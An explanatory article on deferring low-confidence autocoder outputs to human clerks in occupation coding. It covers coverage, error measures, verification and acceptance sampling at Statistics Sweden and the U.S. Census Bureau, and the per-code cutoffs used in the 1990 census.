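# Sending uncertain model outputs to human reviewers: evidence from automated occupation coding

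## How a classifier hands uncertain cases to people

Occupation coding means assigning a code from an official list of occupations to a written description of someone's job. Censuses, labour surveys and health studies depend on it because they can't compare wages or illness across occupations until everyone's answers use the same set of labels. Trained clerks once did all of this by hand. Many agencies now use an autocoder, a program that assigns codes automatically, and send clerks the answers for which the program's confidence is low. Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, in which a model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case on. Occupation coding is useful for studying it because agencies have run such systems on millions of cases and have checked the work of both the clerks and the programs.

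### From a written answer to a code

The American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau sends to households every month, has four written questions about work, covering the employer's name, the kind of business, the person's main occupation and their most important duties. A coder has to choose from 570 occupation codes and 271 industry codes (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*).

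Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely (2014), in *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process*, found 45 records in which the answer to the occupation question was exactly "WAITER IN RESTAURANT". Clerks had given 35 of them code 4110 (waiters and waitresses), seven code 4120 (food servers outside restaurants), and three code 4060 (counter attendants in places such as cafeterias and coffee shops). The ten exceptions may be correct, because clerks also read the employer's name, the business and the duties, and someone who writes "waiter in restaurant" may carry trays in a hospital. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives a similar example from a survey of workplace injuries. A "sanitation worker" who slipped while mopping the floor of a gym was coded as a janitor, though the job title alone could as easily have meant a refuse collector.

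### The route of a case

Until 2012, clerks assigned all of the American Community Survey's industry and occupation codes, more than two million a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *ACS Design and Methodology* (2014) describes the process that replaced all-clerical coding.

The autocoder processes each answer before the clerks do. The 2012 version broke the answer into words and phrases and looked them up in a dictionary that Census staff had built from 1.5 million records that clerks had already coded. "WAITER", "RESTAURANT" and the whole phrase might each point to a code. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then estimated the probability that a clerk would have chosen each candidate code. The most probable code became the autocoder's choice, and its probability became the score.

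The system then compares the score with a threshold, which Zakrzeski and colleagues report as 88% for both industry and occupation. If the score reaches the threshold, the machine's answer stands without human review. Otherwise, the case goes to a clerk, a step called deferral.

Clerks work from the written answers and details such as the person's age, education and location, and they can consult an index of job titles. A clerk who cannot choose a code passes the case to an expert, whom the Bureau calls a referralist. Experts can also use other sources, including state registries and the internet.

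In the last step, experts check the machine by recoding a sample of the cases where its code was accepted, without seeing that code. Where the two codes differ, another expert looks at both and decides, and the Bureau treats that decision as correct.

Late in 2025 the Bureau replaced the dictionary and the regression with a large language model that its contractors had trained on clerks' codes from 2024. Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026), in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*, give its threshold as 0.82. Cases that score lower still go to clerks. The new threshold is not necessarily laxer than 88%, because the two numbers come from different models and only tests can show how accurate the codes at a given score are.

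### What the agencies count

Coverage is the share of all cases in which the machine's answer is accepted without review. Agencies also call it the coding rate, the production rate or the match rate. The deferral rate is one minus coverage.

The share of cases sent to clerks depends on whether a case is a single code or a person. Under the old system, a low score on either industry or occupation sent both codes to a clerk. Beckhusen and colleagues report that the old autocoder could code 54% of industries and 43% of occupations, but both for only 28% of people. Clerks therefore handled the codes for about 72% of people, more than the 57% that the occupation figure would suggest. The language model can code 70% of industries, 68% of occupations, and both for 52% of people.

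Expert referral is a clerk's decision to pass a case to an expert. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Preparation and Processing for Housing Units and Group Quarters*, experts received about 18% of all industry and occupation responses in the years when people coded everything. An autocoder can raise the share of clerks' cases that go to experts without giving the experts more work. Suppose 180 of every 1,000 cases need an expert, and the autocoder handles 600 easier ones. The clerks then have 400 cases, and the same 180 are 45% of them. Beckhusen and coauthors warn their colleagues to watch the referral rate, since a rise in referrals could reduce the savings.

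Accepted-case error, called selective risk in machine-learning papers, is the share of the machine's accepted answers that are wrong. Calculating it requires the correct codes, so agencies build a gold standard, a set of cases whose codes several experts have settled. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics built one for its injury survey. Staff drew 1,000 cases at random and hid the original codes. Three experts, each in a different region, then coded every case independently, and experts in the national office resolved the differences. A national expert concluded that two of the cases could not be reliably assigned an occupation code.

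Because this is slow and expensive, many studies instead report a disagreement rate, which is the share of cases in which two coders, human or machine, give different codes. This is not an error rate, because the clerk may be the one who is wrong when a machine and a clerk disagree. Both may also be wrong when they agree, and a machine trained on clerks' codes has probably learned some of the clerks' mistakes.

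Among experts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the disagreement rate is only loosely tied to the error rate. On average, two experts agreed in only 70.4% of cases. Measure attributes part of the disagreement to job titles like "firefighter/paramedic", which has two codes in the official list and nothing in the answer to decide between them. If every case has exactly one right code, at least one expert in each disagreeing pair is wrong, so the experts' average error rate must have been at least half of 29.6%, or 14.8%. It could have been much higher, because pairs who chose the same wrong code count as agreeing.

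In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) argue that job descriptions have no single objective code, apart from the specific examples printed in the official index. They cite studies in which agreement between coders ranged from 44% to 71%, and note that the same coder may code the same description differently on different days. If so, a gold standard is a careful judgment, and an error is a departure from that judgment. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C3* allows for this by requiring every coding plan to define what counts as an error and how accurate the coding must be.

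### Reading coverage and error from a list of cases

The answers in the table below are real and keep their original spelling. Chiu (2012) showed them to a federal advisory committee in *Industry and Occupation Data Using the American Community Survey*. The scores and verdicts are invented.

| Kind of business | Occupation | Score | Machine's code, against the gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NON-PROFIT LAW FIRM | ATTORNEY | 0.99 | right |
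| RESTAURANT | COOK | 0.97 | right |
| HIGH SCHOOL | COUNSELOR | 0.95 | right |
| PROPERTY MANAGEMENT | PROPERTY MANAGER | 0.93 | right |
| CONSTRUCTION CONTRACTER | BRIDGE CARPENTER | 0.87 | wrong |
| PIZZA | HE MAKES PIZZAS | 0.81 | right |
| BURYING PEOPLE | I BURY THE DEAD | 0.72 | right |
| MEAT PROCESSING | MEAT PROCESSING | 0.58 | wrong |
| CHILED CARE | BBOSS | 0.41 | right |
| GOVERNMENT | D | 0.12 | wrong |

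With the threshold at 0.90, the machine keeps the top four cases and gets them all right, so coverage is 40% and the error rate among accepted cases is zero. At 0.80 it keeps six cases and gets one wrong, for 60% coverage and about 17% error. At 0.50 it keeps eight and gets two wrong, for 80% coverage and 25% error. Plotting error against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. Error usually rises with coverage, though not at every step. Here, a threshold of 0.85 gives one error in five cases, and lowering it to 0.80 adds a correct answer, which reduces the error rate to one in six.

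The error rate for accepted cases is an average over everything above the threshold, so it can look tolerable even when the cases added by lowering the threshold have a very high error rate. Thompson and colleagues compared their finished occupation model with clerks' codes on records held out from training. Disagreement was 8.35% at 50% coverage and 13.43% at 60%. For every 1,000 cases, that means about 42 disagreements among the first 500 and about 81 among the first 600, so the model and the clerks disagreed on about 39 of the 100 added cases.

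### Total error

A user of the published statistics has no reason to care whether a person or a machine made a particular mistake. What matters to that user is the error rate of the finished file:

**total error = (coverage × accepted-case error) + (deferral rate × human error on deferred cases)**

"Human error" here means the errors that remain in the human-coded cases after both the clerks and the experts have finished. For example, if the machine's answer stands in 600 of 1,000 cases and 4% of those are wrong, that makes 24 errors. If people code the other 400 and get 12% wrong, that adds 48, for a total of 72 errors, or 7.2%. Two thirds of the errors come from the cases people coded, so halving the human error rate would remove 24 errors, while halving the machine's would remove 12.

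The 12% figure is much higher than clerks' usual error rate, but deferred cases are not a representative sample of their work. The classifier's score tends to be low when an answer is vague, very short or split between two codes, and people also find such answers hard to code. For example, even a well-trained clerk cannot tell from the answer "D" what someone does for the government.

Suppose the same clerks would miscode only 2% of the 600 cases that the machine kept. If they coded all 1,000 cases themselves, they would make 12 errors on those 600 and 48 on the other 400, for a total of 60 errors, or 6%. An agency probably has that 6% rate on file from before it had an autocoder, but it is the wrong rate to use in the formula. It would give 24 errors among the deferred cases instead of 48, and a total error rate of 4.8% instead of 7.2%.

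In this example, the clerks working alone would have made 60 errors, while the combined system makes 72. Adding the machine increased the number of errors even though its 4% error rate is lower than the clerks' 6%, because the two rates describe different cases. The machine coded only the easy cases, and the clerks would have been wrong half as often on those. An agency might still accept 12 more errors per 1,000 cases to avoid 600 reviews, but it should know about the extra errors when it decides.

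Human error on deferred cases does not always exceed the overall rate by so much, because cases that are hard for a model are not always hard for people. The 2012 dictionary included a complete written answer only if it had appeared at least 15 times, so an unusual job title could score low even if any clerk would recognise it. "I BURY THE DEAD" is perhaps an example. As the share of such answers among deferred cases grows, the clerks' error rate moves closer to their ordinary rate. A better model that learns to code these answers will leave the clerks with harder cases and a higher error rate. A stricter threshold sends clerks some easier cases and lowers their error rate, so the human term in the formula changes with coverage.

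Agencies therefore need to measure human error on deferred cases directly, but they have not always done so. Thompson and colleagues hoped their autocoder would code most of the straightforward answers so that clerks could concentrate on the complex ones. They report how often the autocoder disagreed with clerks at each level of coverage, but give no separate error rate for clerks on the complex cases.

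An agency that builds such a system has to choose a confidence threshold. It can require the model to meet the standard it sets for clerks, choose the threshold with the lowest total error, or weigh the harm of a mistake against the work of a review. It also needs a way to find errors among the accepted cases, since normally nobody checks them again. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes a model that read occupation codes from Norwegian census sheets. Reviewers saw only the images on which the model had the lowest confidence or had produced an invalid code, and they found many errors in the rarest codes. The paper suggests that a later review might add a random 3% of the images on which the model was confident, which would give a first measure of the errors among them.

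## How statistical agencies check human coders

Agencies were measuring clerks' errors long before they had autocoders. In one well-documented case, Statistics Sweden hired around 300 temporary coders for each census, and coding the 1970 census took more than 300 person-years. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes how the office defined and searched for coding errors, and how many its checkers missed.

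### What counted as an error

Lyberg assumes that each person has one true code for each variable, and treats any other code as an error. In practice, the code chosen by a majority of experts serves as the true code. This definition covers only clerks' mistakes in coding what respondents wrote; respondents' own mistakes need a different remedy. In Lyberg's example, a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on the form. The correct code is then the one for brain surgeons, and a clerk who enters the code for dentists has made a coding error, even though that code matches the person's real job.

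The first digit of an occupation code stands for a broad group and each further digit narrows it, so the seriousness of an error depends on which digit is wrong. A clerk who gets the first digit wrong puts the person in the wrong group at every level, but a mistake in only the last digit doesn't affect a table of broad groups. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many digits it covers.

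Errors can also cancel out. If clerks code 50 carpenters as joiners and 50 joiners as carpenters, the published totals are right, although 100 people have the wrong code. Lyberg calls the 100 wrong codes gross errors and the difference that remains in the totals, here zero, the net error. Gross errors matter when someone uses the individual records. A researcher studying lung disease among miners, stone-cutters and house-painters will select some people from other trades and miss the miners recorded under another code.

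Coding errors distort studies of job changes even more, because a person who stays in the same job but is given a different code appears to have moved. P. O. Olofsson examined this in the Swedish labour force survey in 1965. According to Lyberg, only 40% of the apparent moves between one-digit occupation groups and 30% of those between two-digit groups were real, and the rest were due to coding errors.

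### Error rates in three censuses

The evaluation of the 1965 census took place in 1967 and covered four variables, including industry, which has a three-digit code, but not occupation. Three especially skilled coders each coded a sample of census forms without seeing the others' codes. If at least two agreed, the evaluators took their code as correct, and an expert settled cases where all three differed. The evaluators then compared these codes with the clerks' original codes. In one part of the sample, the clerks miscoded industry in 80 of 548 cases, or 14.6%. For a person's relationship to the head of the household, which needs only one digit, they made 19 errors in 1,147 cases.

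The figure for industry is probably somewhat too high. The three skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of the industry cases. When they split two to one, the method counted a clerk's choice of the minority code as an error, which Lyberg calls a dubious procedure.

Evaluators of the 1970 census included occupation in their review and found that 13.5% of the codes were still wrong after checkers had verified them. For 1975 the figure was almost 8%.

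Changes to the coding task may also have contributed to that fall. Statistics Sweden had merged some occupations that clerks found hard to tell apart, such as chemists and physicists, or tailors and dressmakers, so confusing them counted as an error in 1970 but not in 1975. The office also told clerks to use the codes for "non-specified" occupations more often when an answer was vague, and it gave them fewer variables to code.

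The experts who supplied the true codes were not very consistent either. Five of them coded the same 1970 material twice, and Lyberg found the differences between each expert's two attempts disturbingly large. Elsewhere Lyberg mentions coders who changed more than 10% of their codes the second time. Some of the 13.5% may therefore come from the experts' inconsistency rather than the clerks' errors.

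### Checking with the first code in view

In dependent verification, a clerk codes a case and a verifier then looks at both the written answer and the clerk's code. The verifier keeps the code if it seems right and replaces it otherwise. This method is quick and fairly cheap, and Statistics Sweden used it in the 1965 census largely without questioning it.

Dependent verification achieved little in the 1967 evaluation. Verifiers reduced the 80 industry errors to 53, a 34% cut that left an error rate of 9.7%. They reduced the 19 errors in household relationship to nine, a 53% cut. Statistics Sweden came to assume, as a rule of thumb, that dependent verifiers miss 50% of errors. Lyberg and Dean's *Automated Coding of Survey Responses* (1992), a review of practice in several countries, reports that verifiers often corrected less than half of the errors and sometimes considerably less. Harris's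 *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, which describes the coding of medical records at the U.S. National Center for Health Statistics, reports that verifiers in some cases accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw.

Lyberg's explanation is that the code already on the form influences the verifier's judgement. Harris reports that dependent verifiers often let a wrong code stand but almost never changed a right one to a wrong one. This supports Lyberg's explanation, because verifiers who were simply careless would probably have spoiled some correct codes too. Harris also reports that dependent verification works better for items that need no judgement, such as age or place of birth. A wrong occupation code is often plausible, so a verifier who asks only whether it could be right will tend to let it through. A clerk who sees a machine's suggested code is in much the same position.

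Disputed cases explain some of the poor result for industry, since a verifier could reasonably leave a code that one of three skilled coders also chose. They do not explain the result for household relationship, where the skilled coders disagreed on only five of 1,152 cases and the verifiers still missed about half of the errors. That estimate is imprecise because there were only 19 errors.

Verifying the codes cost more than 20% of what the original coding did. Lyberg argues that the money was not wasted, because people code more carefully when they know someone will check their work, but gives no measurement of this effect.

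Agencies usually have weaker coders assign the codes and stronger coders verify them, but swapping these roles could have left fewer errors at the same cost. Suppose the weaker group gets 20% of codes wrong, the stronger group gets 10% wrong, and verifiers from either group catch half of the errors. In 1,000 cases, the usual arrangement produces 200 errors, and 100 remain after checking. If the groups swap roles, the stronger group makes 100 errors and 50 remain. The swap helps even if the weaker group is poor at verifying, as long as it doesn't change correct codes, because it starts with only 100 errors, as many as the usual arrangement leaves after checking. Planners suggested the swap for the 1965 and 1970 censuses, but Lyberg reports a "psychological resistance among management" to the idea.

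### Checking without the first code

In independent verification, the second person codes the case from the written answer alone. A person or a computer program then compares the codes and applies a rule to choose the final one. The 1960 U.S. census used three coders and accepted a code if at least two of them chose it. If all three differed, the case needed separate treatment.

In a cheaper version, two coders code each case and a third codes it only if they disagree. This produces the same majority codes as the full scheme, because a third coder cannot outvote two who agree. The United States and Sweden used this version in their 1970 censuses.

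Using a third coder only when the first two disagree saves a lot of work if coders usually agree. In a study of cause-of-death coding that Harris describes, three coders agreed unanimously in 90.3% of cases. From the pattern of disagreements, Harris calculated that two coders could settle more than 93% of cases without a third. In the same study, a unanimous code was correct 98.5% of the time, but a code chosen by only two of the three was correct slightly less than 80% of the time. Overall, the majority code was correct in about 97% of cases.

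Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding by G. F. P. Boston of the British census office, in which an expert reviewed codes that independent coders had agreed on. The expert judged between 0.7% and 1.8% of these codes wrong. The figures are rough because they rely on one expert's judgement, but they are far below the error rates that remained after dependent verification in Sweden.

The majority rule has a weakness when coders differ in skill. Suppose the instructions say to enter code 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later instruction says to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a colleague who read both, and the agency will record an error against the careful coder. Staff at the U.S. health department tested whether poor coders hurt good coders' results in this way and rejected the hypothesis. Lyberg still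 thought it must happen occasionally, especially in a census, where coders keep receiving new instructions and some learn them late.

Independent verification is also slow and expensive. Each verifier has to code from scratch, and the agency has to hide the first code by masking it, copying the form or having clerks write their codes on separate sheets. The cost kept Statistics Sweden from using the method for the whole 1970 census, but by 1986 the agency had largely replaced dependent verification with it.

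### Accepting or rejecting a batch

To keep the cost down, agencies can check a sample of each clerk's work. In acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, the agency has a verifier check a random sample from a batch and counts the errors. The batch passes if the count is no higher than a fixed limit, called the acceptance number. Otherwise, someone recodes the entire batch.

In the early 1980s, each clerk at the National Center for Health Statistics coded death records in batches of about 2,500 to 3,000. Under one plan that Harris describes, the Center checked a sample of 90 records from each batch. It accepted the whole batch if the sample had seven errors or fewer, and otherwise had the whole batch coded again.

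If a share *p* of the clerk's codes is wrong and the verifier finds every error in the sample, the chance that the batch passes is the binomial probability of seven errors or fewer in 90 draws:

**P(accept) = Σ C(90, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 7**

If the verifier misses half of the errors, *p*/2 takes the place of *p*.

| Share of codes wrong | Errors in 3,000 records | Chance of passing if the verifier finds every error | Chance of passing if the verifier misses half |
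|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 120 | 97% | over 99% |
| 6% | 180 | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 300 | 31% | 92% |
| 14% | 420 | 5% | 71% |

A verifier who misses half of the errors makes little difference to good batches, which would have passed anyway, but can let bad batches pass. A batch with 420 errors almost always fails under a perfect verifier but usually passes under this one. This is one reason the Center used independent verification for nearly all of its coding.

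Even with a perfect verifier, a sample of 90 often fails to catch a batch with moderately many errors. The Center's earlier plan, which used 900 records and an acceptance number of 45, passed a batch with 6% errors only 11% of the time, compared with 83% for the smaller sample. The Center accepted the weaker protection because its clerks' average error rate was stable at about 3%, so bad batches were rare. Together with the move from three coders to two, the smaller samples cut the resources used to measure medical coding quality by 75%. Harris acknowledges that the smaller sample would be slower to reveal a general decline in the clerks' work.

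A batch that passes acceptance sampling still contains nearly all of its errors. If a batch has 180 errors, the sample includes only five or six of them on average. Acceptance sampling keeps out the worst batches and puts pressure on clerks, but an agency that wants to know the error rate of its finished file still has to estimate it.

The method also depends on clerks usually meeting the standard. The Center's plan would have rejected more than nine in ten batches from clerks with a 13.5% error rate, the level that remained in Swedish occupation coding in 1970. Lyberg says more generally that when the usual error rate is above the desired one, so many batches fail that checking everything may be cheaper.

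Agencies vary how much of each clerk's work they check. In the 1965 Swedish census, verifiers checked all the work of some clerks, mostly inexperienced ones, and only samples of the others' work. A clerk whose error rate is low enough moves from full to sampled checking, and goes back to full checking if errors build up. One way to decide when to switch, which W. H. Cook proposed in 1959, is to count a clerk's errors over a set number of forms.

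Clerks can also practise on a master set, a collection of cases whose codes are already known. Statistics Sweden built one for the 1970 census and had clerks work on it for two weeks before they coded real forms. A master set can show which clerks need more training and which categories nobody applies consistently.

### How often coders agree today

Most recent studies report agreement, and the figures are low at the most detailed levels. *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (2019) compared the codes that several German agencies had given to the same survey answers. At four digits, the agencies' agreement had a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

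**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Two coders seldom agree by chance when they have hundreds of codes to choose from. If chance agreement were 3%, a kappa of 0.5 would mean the agencies gave the same code in 51.5% of cases.

In health research, Langezaal and colleagues used 36,062 job descriptions from a study called AsiaLymph, for which human coders had agreed with one another in 51% to 56% of cases. Those coders were also assigning four-digit codes, from an international classification that has 390 of them. The experts in the U.S. injury survey agreed more often, in 70.4% of cases, and they worked under a single agency's rules.

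Disagreement can remain high even when the categories are broad. In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues used a program called CASCOT to recode the Dutch answers to a European survey of older people. Even at the one-digit level, the program's code differed from the survey's original code for 28% of last jobs and 30% of current jobs. The paper uses the program's codes as the benchmark and counts the differences as errors in the survey, but the percentages measure only disagreement.

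How much a disagreement matters depends on how the codes are used. The German study also converted occupations into scores for social status, and the reliability of those scores was between 0.82 and 0.90. Many of the agencies' disagreements must have been between occupations of similar status. A researcher who needs only status scores can tolerate such disagreements, even though they would be a problem for someone who needs to find every welder.

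### Vague answers and careless coding

Two coders may disagree because one of them misread the answer or forgot a rule. Better training can reduce these mistakes, but it cannot reduce disagreement over answers that fit several codes, like "firefighter/paramedic" in the U.S. injury survey.

In an evaluation of the Swedish labour force survey, staff noted the main causes of each wrong industry code in a sample. According to Lyberg, only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the classification itself or from the manuals and other aids used to apply it. This result covers only industry codes in one survey, but it suggests that most of the errors would have occurred even if the coders had been perfectly careful.

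A panel of skilled coders can help tell the causes of disagreement apart in individual cases. The 1967 evaluation classed a clerk's error as "very serious" if all three skilled coders agreed on a different code. The answer was then probably clear, and the clerk probably made a mistake. If the panel split two to one and the clerk sided with the minority, the evaluation called the disagreement "less serious". In these cases, the wording of the answer or the rules for coding it are more likely to be the cause.

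Agreement within a panel does not prove that an answer was clear. Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug (2016), in *Classifying Open-Ended Reports*, studied job descriptions from the Current Population Survey, a U.S. labour survey, each coded by two people. Coders agreed less on longer descriptions, although these presumably contain more information. An experiment then showed that extra words reduced agreement for job titles that were easy to classify but slightly increased it for difficult ones. The German comparison of agencies also found less agreement on longer answers.

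Conrad and colleagues also asked coders to explain their decisions aloud, and found that the coders relied on informal rules based on superficial features of a description. Such rules can lead coders to agree on the wrong code. For example, if every coder in an office habitually assigns the one-word answer "engineer" to civil engineering, they will always agree, but they will be wrong about every mechanical or electrical engineer who gave that answer. Coders have little reason to depart from such a habit when an answer is short, but the details in a longer answer may lead them to choose different codes.

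Some disagreement comes from different conventions, and the German agencies differed systematically in some of their codes. They each judged between 1.8% and 4.9% of answers impossible to code, but applied that label differently. The paper recommends common coding rules, which should make agencies' data easier to compare. A shared rule for vague answers will raise the agreement rate without adding information about the respondent's job.

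An agency can get the information coders need by asking better questions. *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (2025) cites research in which the wording of occupation questions affected the length and detail of people's answers, which in turn affected how reliably the answers were coded. After the answers are collected, sending a vague one to a clerk, or to a second clerk, will not resolve it unless that person has information the first coder lacked. In the 1975 census, Statistics Sweden let clerks use the "non-specified" codes more freely. It then gathered complete information on a sample of the vague cases and used it to estimate how many people belonged in each detailed occupation. This made the totals more accurate, but the individual records kept their vague codes.

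## The 1990 US census: a separate cutoff for each code

In 1980 the U.S. Census Bureau coded every industry and occupation answer by hand, which took 13 months and up to 1,200 clerks. For the 1990 census, a program processed the answers first and clerks coded the ones it left. According to the Census Bureau's *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* (1993), the program coded about 47% of the 44.3 million answers, and the work took seven months with just over 600 clerks at its peak. Nobody checked the program's codes apart from a quality sample, so the Bureau set a separate cutoff for each industry and occupation code to decide which results to accept.

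### How the program scored a match

*Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau*, by Gillman and Appel, describes the program, which the Bureau called the Automated Industry and Occupation Coding System. The system compared written answers with a database of phrases, 20,593 for industry and 30,359 for occupation, each with a code. Staff took the original phrases from the index that clerks had used in 1980.

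Every word in the database had two weights, one for industry and one for occupation. "Restaurant", for example, is a strong clue to someone's industry but a weak clue to their occupation, since restaurants employ cooks, waiters and managers. The Bureau derived the weights from entropy, which measures how evenly a word's phrases are spread over the codes. A word whose phrases all have the same code has an entropy of zero, and a word spread equally over eight codes has an entropy of three bits. The fewer codes and phrases a word appeared with, the higher its weight.

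The program standardized the words in an answer and sorted them by weight. A few special words triggered fixed rules that could assign a code directly. Otherwise, the program took a heavily weighted word, retrieved every phrase that contained it, and scored each phrase by how well it fitted the answer. It chose the code of the highest-scoring phrase if that score was above a minimum, and tried another word if not. Given "waiter in restaurant" as an occupation, it would probably have started with "waiter" and turned to "restaurant" only if no phrase containing "waiter" fitted.

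The winning phrase's score measured how good the match was, not the probability that the code was correct. At the same score, one code could be almost certainly right and another little better than a guess. A single cutoff for all codes would therefore have accepted many errors in the difficult codes and sent clerks many correct answers in the easy ones.

### Setting the cutoff

Chen, Creecy and Appel published the Bureau's procedure in 1993. It needs a file of test cases for which experts have already supplied the correct codes. Staff run the program on the file and then do the following for each code:

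1. Collect all the test cases to which the program gave that code.
2. Sort them by score, with the highest first.
3. Go down the list and calculate the cumulative match rate, which is the share of cases so far in which the program's code matches the experts' code.
4. Set the cutoff at the lowest score at which the cumulative match rate still meets the target.

The targets for the 1990 census were 85% for industry and 80% for occupation. The invented list below shows how the procedure works for one occupation code with 12 test cases.

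| Case | Score | Program's code | Cumulative match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | right | 100% |
| 2 | 95 | right | 100% |
| 3 | 93 | right | 100% |
| 4 | 90 | wrong | 75% |
| 5 | 88 | right | 80% |
| 6 | 84 | right | 83% |
| 7 | 81 | right | 86% |
| 8 | 77 | right | 88% |
| 9 | 72 | wrong | 78% |
| 10 | 70 | right | 80% |
| 11 | 64 | wrong | 73% |
| 12 | 58 | wrong | 67% |

With a target of 80%, the cutoff is 70. The program would accept ten of these cases, and eight would be right. The rate dips below 80% at cases 4 and 9, so a rule that stopped at the first dip would accept only three cases.

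A cutoff based on so few cases is unstable, because one changed verdict can move it. If the experts had judged the program right about case 9, the cutoff would fall to 64 and the number of accepted cases would rise from 10 to 11. If they had judged it wrong about case 10, the cutoff would rise to 77 and the number would fall to 8.

When the list is short, a code that the program often assigns wrongly can also pass by luck. Suppose the program is right only 60% of the time when it assigns a certain code. In a list of ten cases, there is a 17% chance that at least eight are right, which would be enough to accept all ten. In a list of 100 cases, the chance of reaching 80% is less than one in 10,000. The real risk is higher because the procedure tries every possible cutoff and keeps the lowest one that passes, which gives a code many chances to pass by luck. Machine-learning researchers later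 developed methods that add a margin to allow for this. One of the Bureau's test files had 150 cases for each code. Even if the program accepted 150 cases for a code and got 80% right, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

Errors at the top of the list matter most. If the highest-scoring case is wrong, the next four must all be right for the rate to reach 80%, and the next 16 must be right to meet a target of 94%. Gillman and Appel found that codes for which the program accepted few or no cases usually had a few wrong answers with very high scores. Correcting those errors could allow the program to accept many more cases.

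Average accuracy over all accepted cases can hide poor results among the less certain ones. The Bureau's program could also assign an industry code by looking up the employer's name in a regional list. In a test with 2,515 cases, exact matches produced 257 codes, all of them right. Staff then let the program accept similar names as well, with a target of 90% accuracy. It met the target, with 266 of 294 codes right, but only nine of the 37 additional codes were right. Clerks would almost certainly have done better on those 37 cases.

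Tied scores tend to make the cutoff stricter. If cases 9 to 12 in the table all had a score of 70, the program would have to accept all four or none of them. Accepting all four would lower the match rate to 67%, so the cutoff would rise to 77. The program often gave many cases the same score, and its match rates on two test files were at least five percentage points above the targets. A neural network from the company Smart Software produced fewer ties, and its match rates of 86.6% for industry and 82.9% for occupation were much closer to the same targets.

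### What the audit found in 1990

To audit the 1990 coding, the Census Bureau had three clerks independently code each sampled case. It counted the program or a clerk as wrong if at least two clerks agreed on a different code. If all three clerks chose different codes, it counted no error. The table shows the Bureau's results, with accuracy figures converted to error rates.

| Coded by | Share of industry answers | Industry error | Share of occupation answers | Occupation error |
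|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 57.8% | 10% | 36.8% | 13% |
| Clerks | 36.0% | 13% | 56.8% | 14% |
| Experts | 6.2% | 14% | 6.4% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 11% | 100% | 13% |

Gillman and Appel report almost the same coverage, 57% for industry and 37% for occupation, but lower error rates for the program, 6.2% and 11.8%. They too credit their figures to the Bureau's quality programme, and neither publication explains the difference. The table covers every answer the program coded, even when the person's other answer went to a clerk. The lower rates may cover only people for whom the program coded both answers, who would be easier cases, but this is a guess. The higher rates are more believable because the program had error rates of 10.3% and 13.9% on a test file of 132,000 cases from the 1980 census.

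All of these rates are probably too low, because the audit counted no error when three clerks gave three different codes. That happened with 9.4% of the industry answers that went to clerks. If each answer has one right code, at least two of the three clerks were wrong in these cases, so counting them would add at least six points to the clerks' industry error rate of 13%.

The audit confirms that the program coded the easier cases. All three clerks agreed on 75.5% of the industry answers that the program coded, but on only 48.2% of those it left to clerks. For occupation, the figures were 67.2% and 45.7%.

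These figures also allow a rough comparison of the program and the clerks on the same answers. When clerks split two to one, one code in three counts as an error, and when they are unanimous, none does. The clerks' error rate on the program's industry answers was therefore at most a third of the 24.5% on which they were not unanimous, or 8.2%. The equivalent limit for occupation is 10.9%. The program's own error rates on those answers were 10% and 13%, so it was less accurate than the clerks by this measure, although its industry error rate looks better than theirs in the table. The comparison favours the clerks, because the audit judged each clerk's code against a majority that the code had helped to form. Even so, the table alone is not evidence that the program made the census more accurate.

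The Bureau estimated that overall error had fallen since 1980 from 13% to 9% for industry and from 18% to 11% for occupation, leaving out cases where referrals to experts made the result unclear. It warned that it had measured the two censuses differently. It also noted that a program is more consistent than hundreds of clerks, because it always assigns the same code to the same answer. But it also repeats its mistakes, which are less likely than clerks' scattered errors to cancel out in the published totals.

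### Stricter cutoffs for continuing surveys

In 1992 the Bureau approved the program for its continuing surveys, such as the Current Population Survey. Permanent clerks coded these surveys and made fewer errors than the temporary clerks who coded the census. Staff tuned the program to the error rates of the clerks it would replace, an approach later developed further for the American Community Survey.

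| | Industry coverage | Industry error | Occupation coverage | Occupation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 census | 57% | 6.2% | 37% | 11.8% |
| Continuing surveys | 44% | 5.3% | 14% | 6.3% |

These figures are Gillman and Appel's, and the survey figures are estimates from test files. In the surveys, the error rate for occupation was about half the census rate, but the program coded well under half the share of answers that it coded in the census. Stricter targets would have reduced coverage anyway, because it then takes many more correct answers to offset each wrong one near the top of a list. But occupation coverage was much lower than the Bureau had expected, and staff were still looking for the reason.

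### Correct codes below the cutoff

Staff used the large 1980 test file to find out where the program lost correct codes and where its errors came from. Of the occupation codes below the cutoff, 66.3% matched the experts' codes, but the score did not separate these from the wrong ones well enough. The match rate does not mean that the cutoffs were too strict, because accepting all of these codes would also have let in the third that were wrong.

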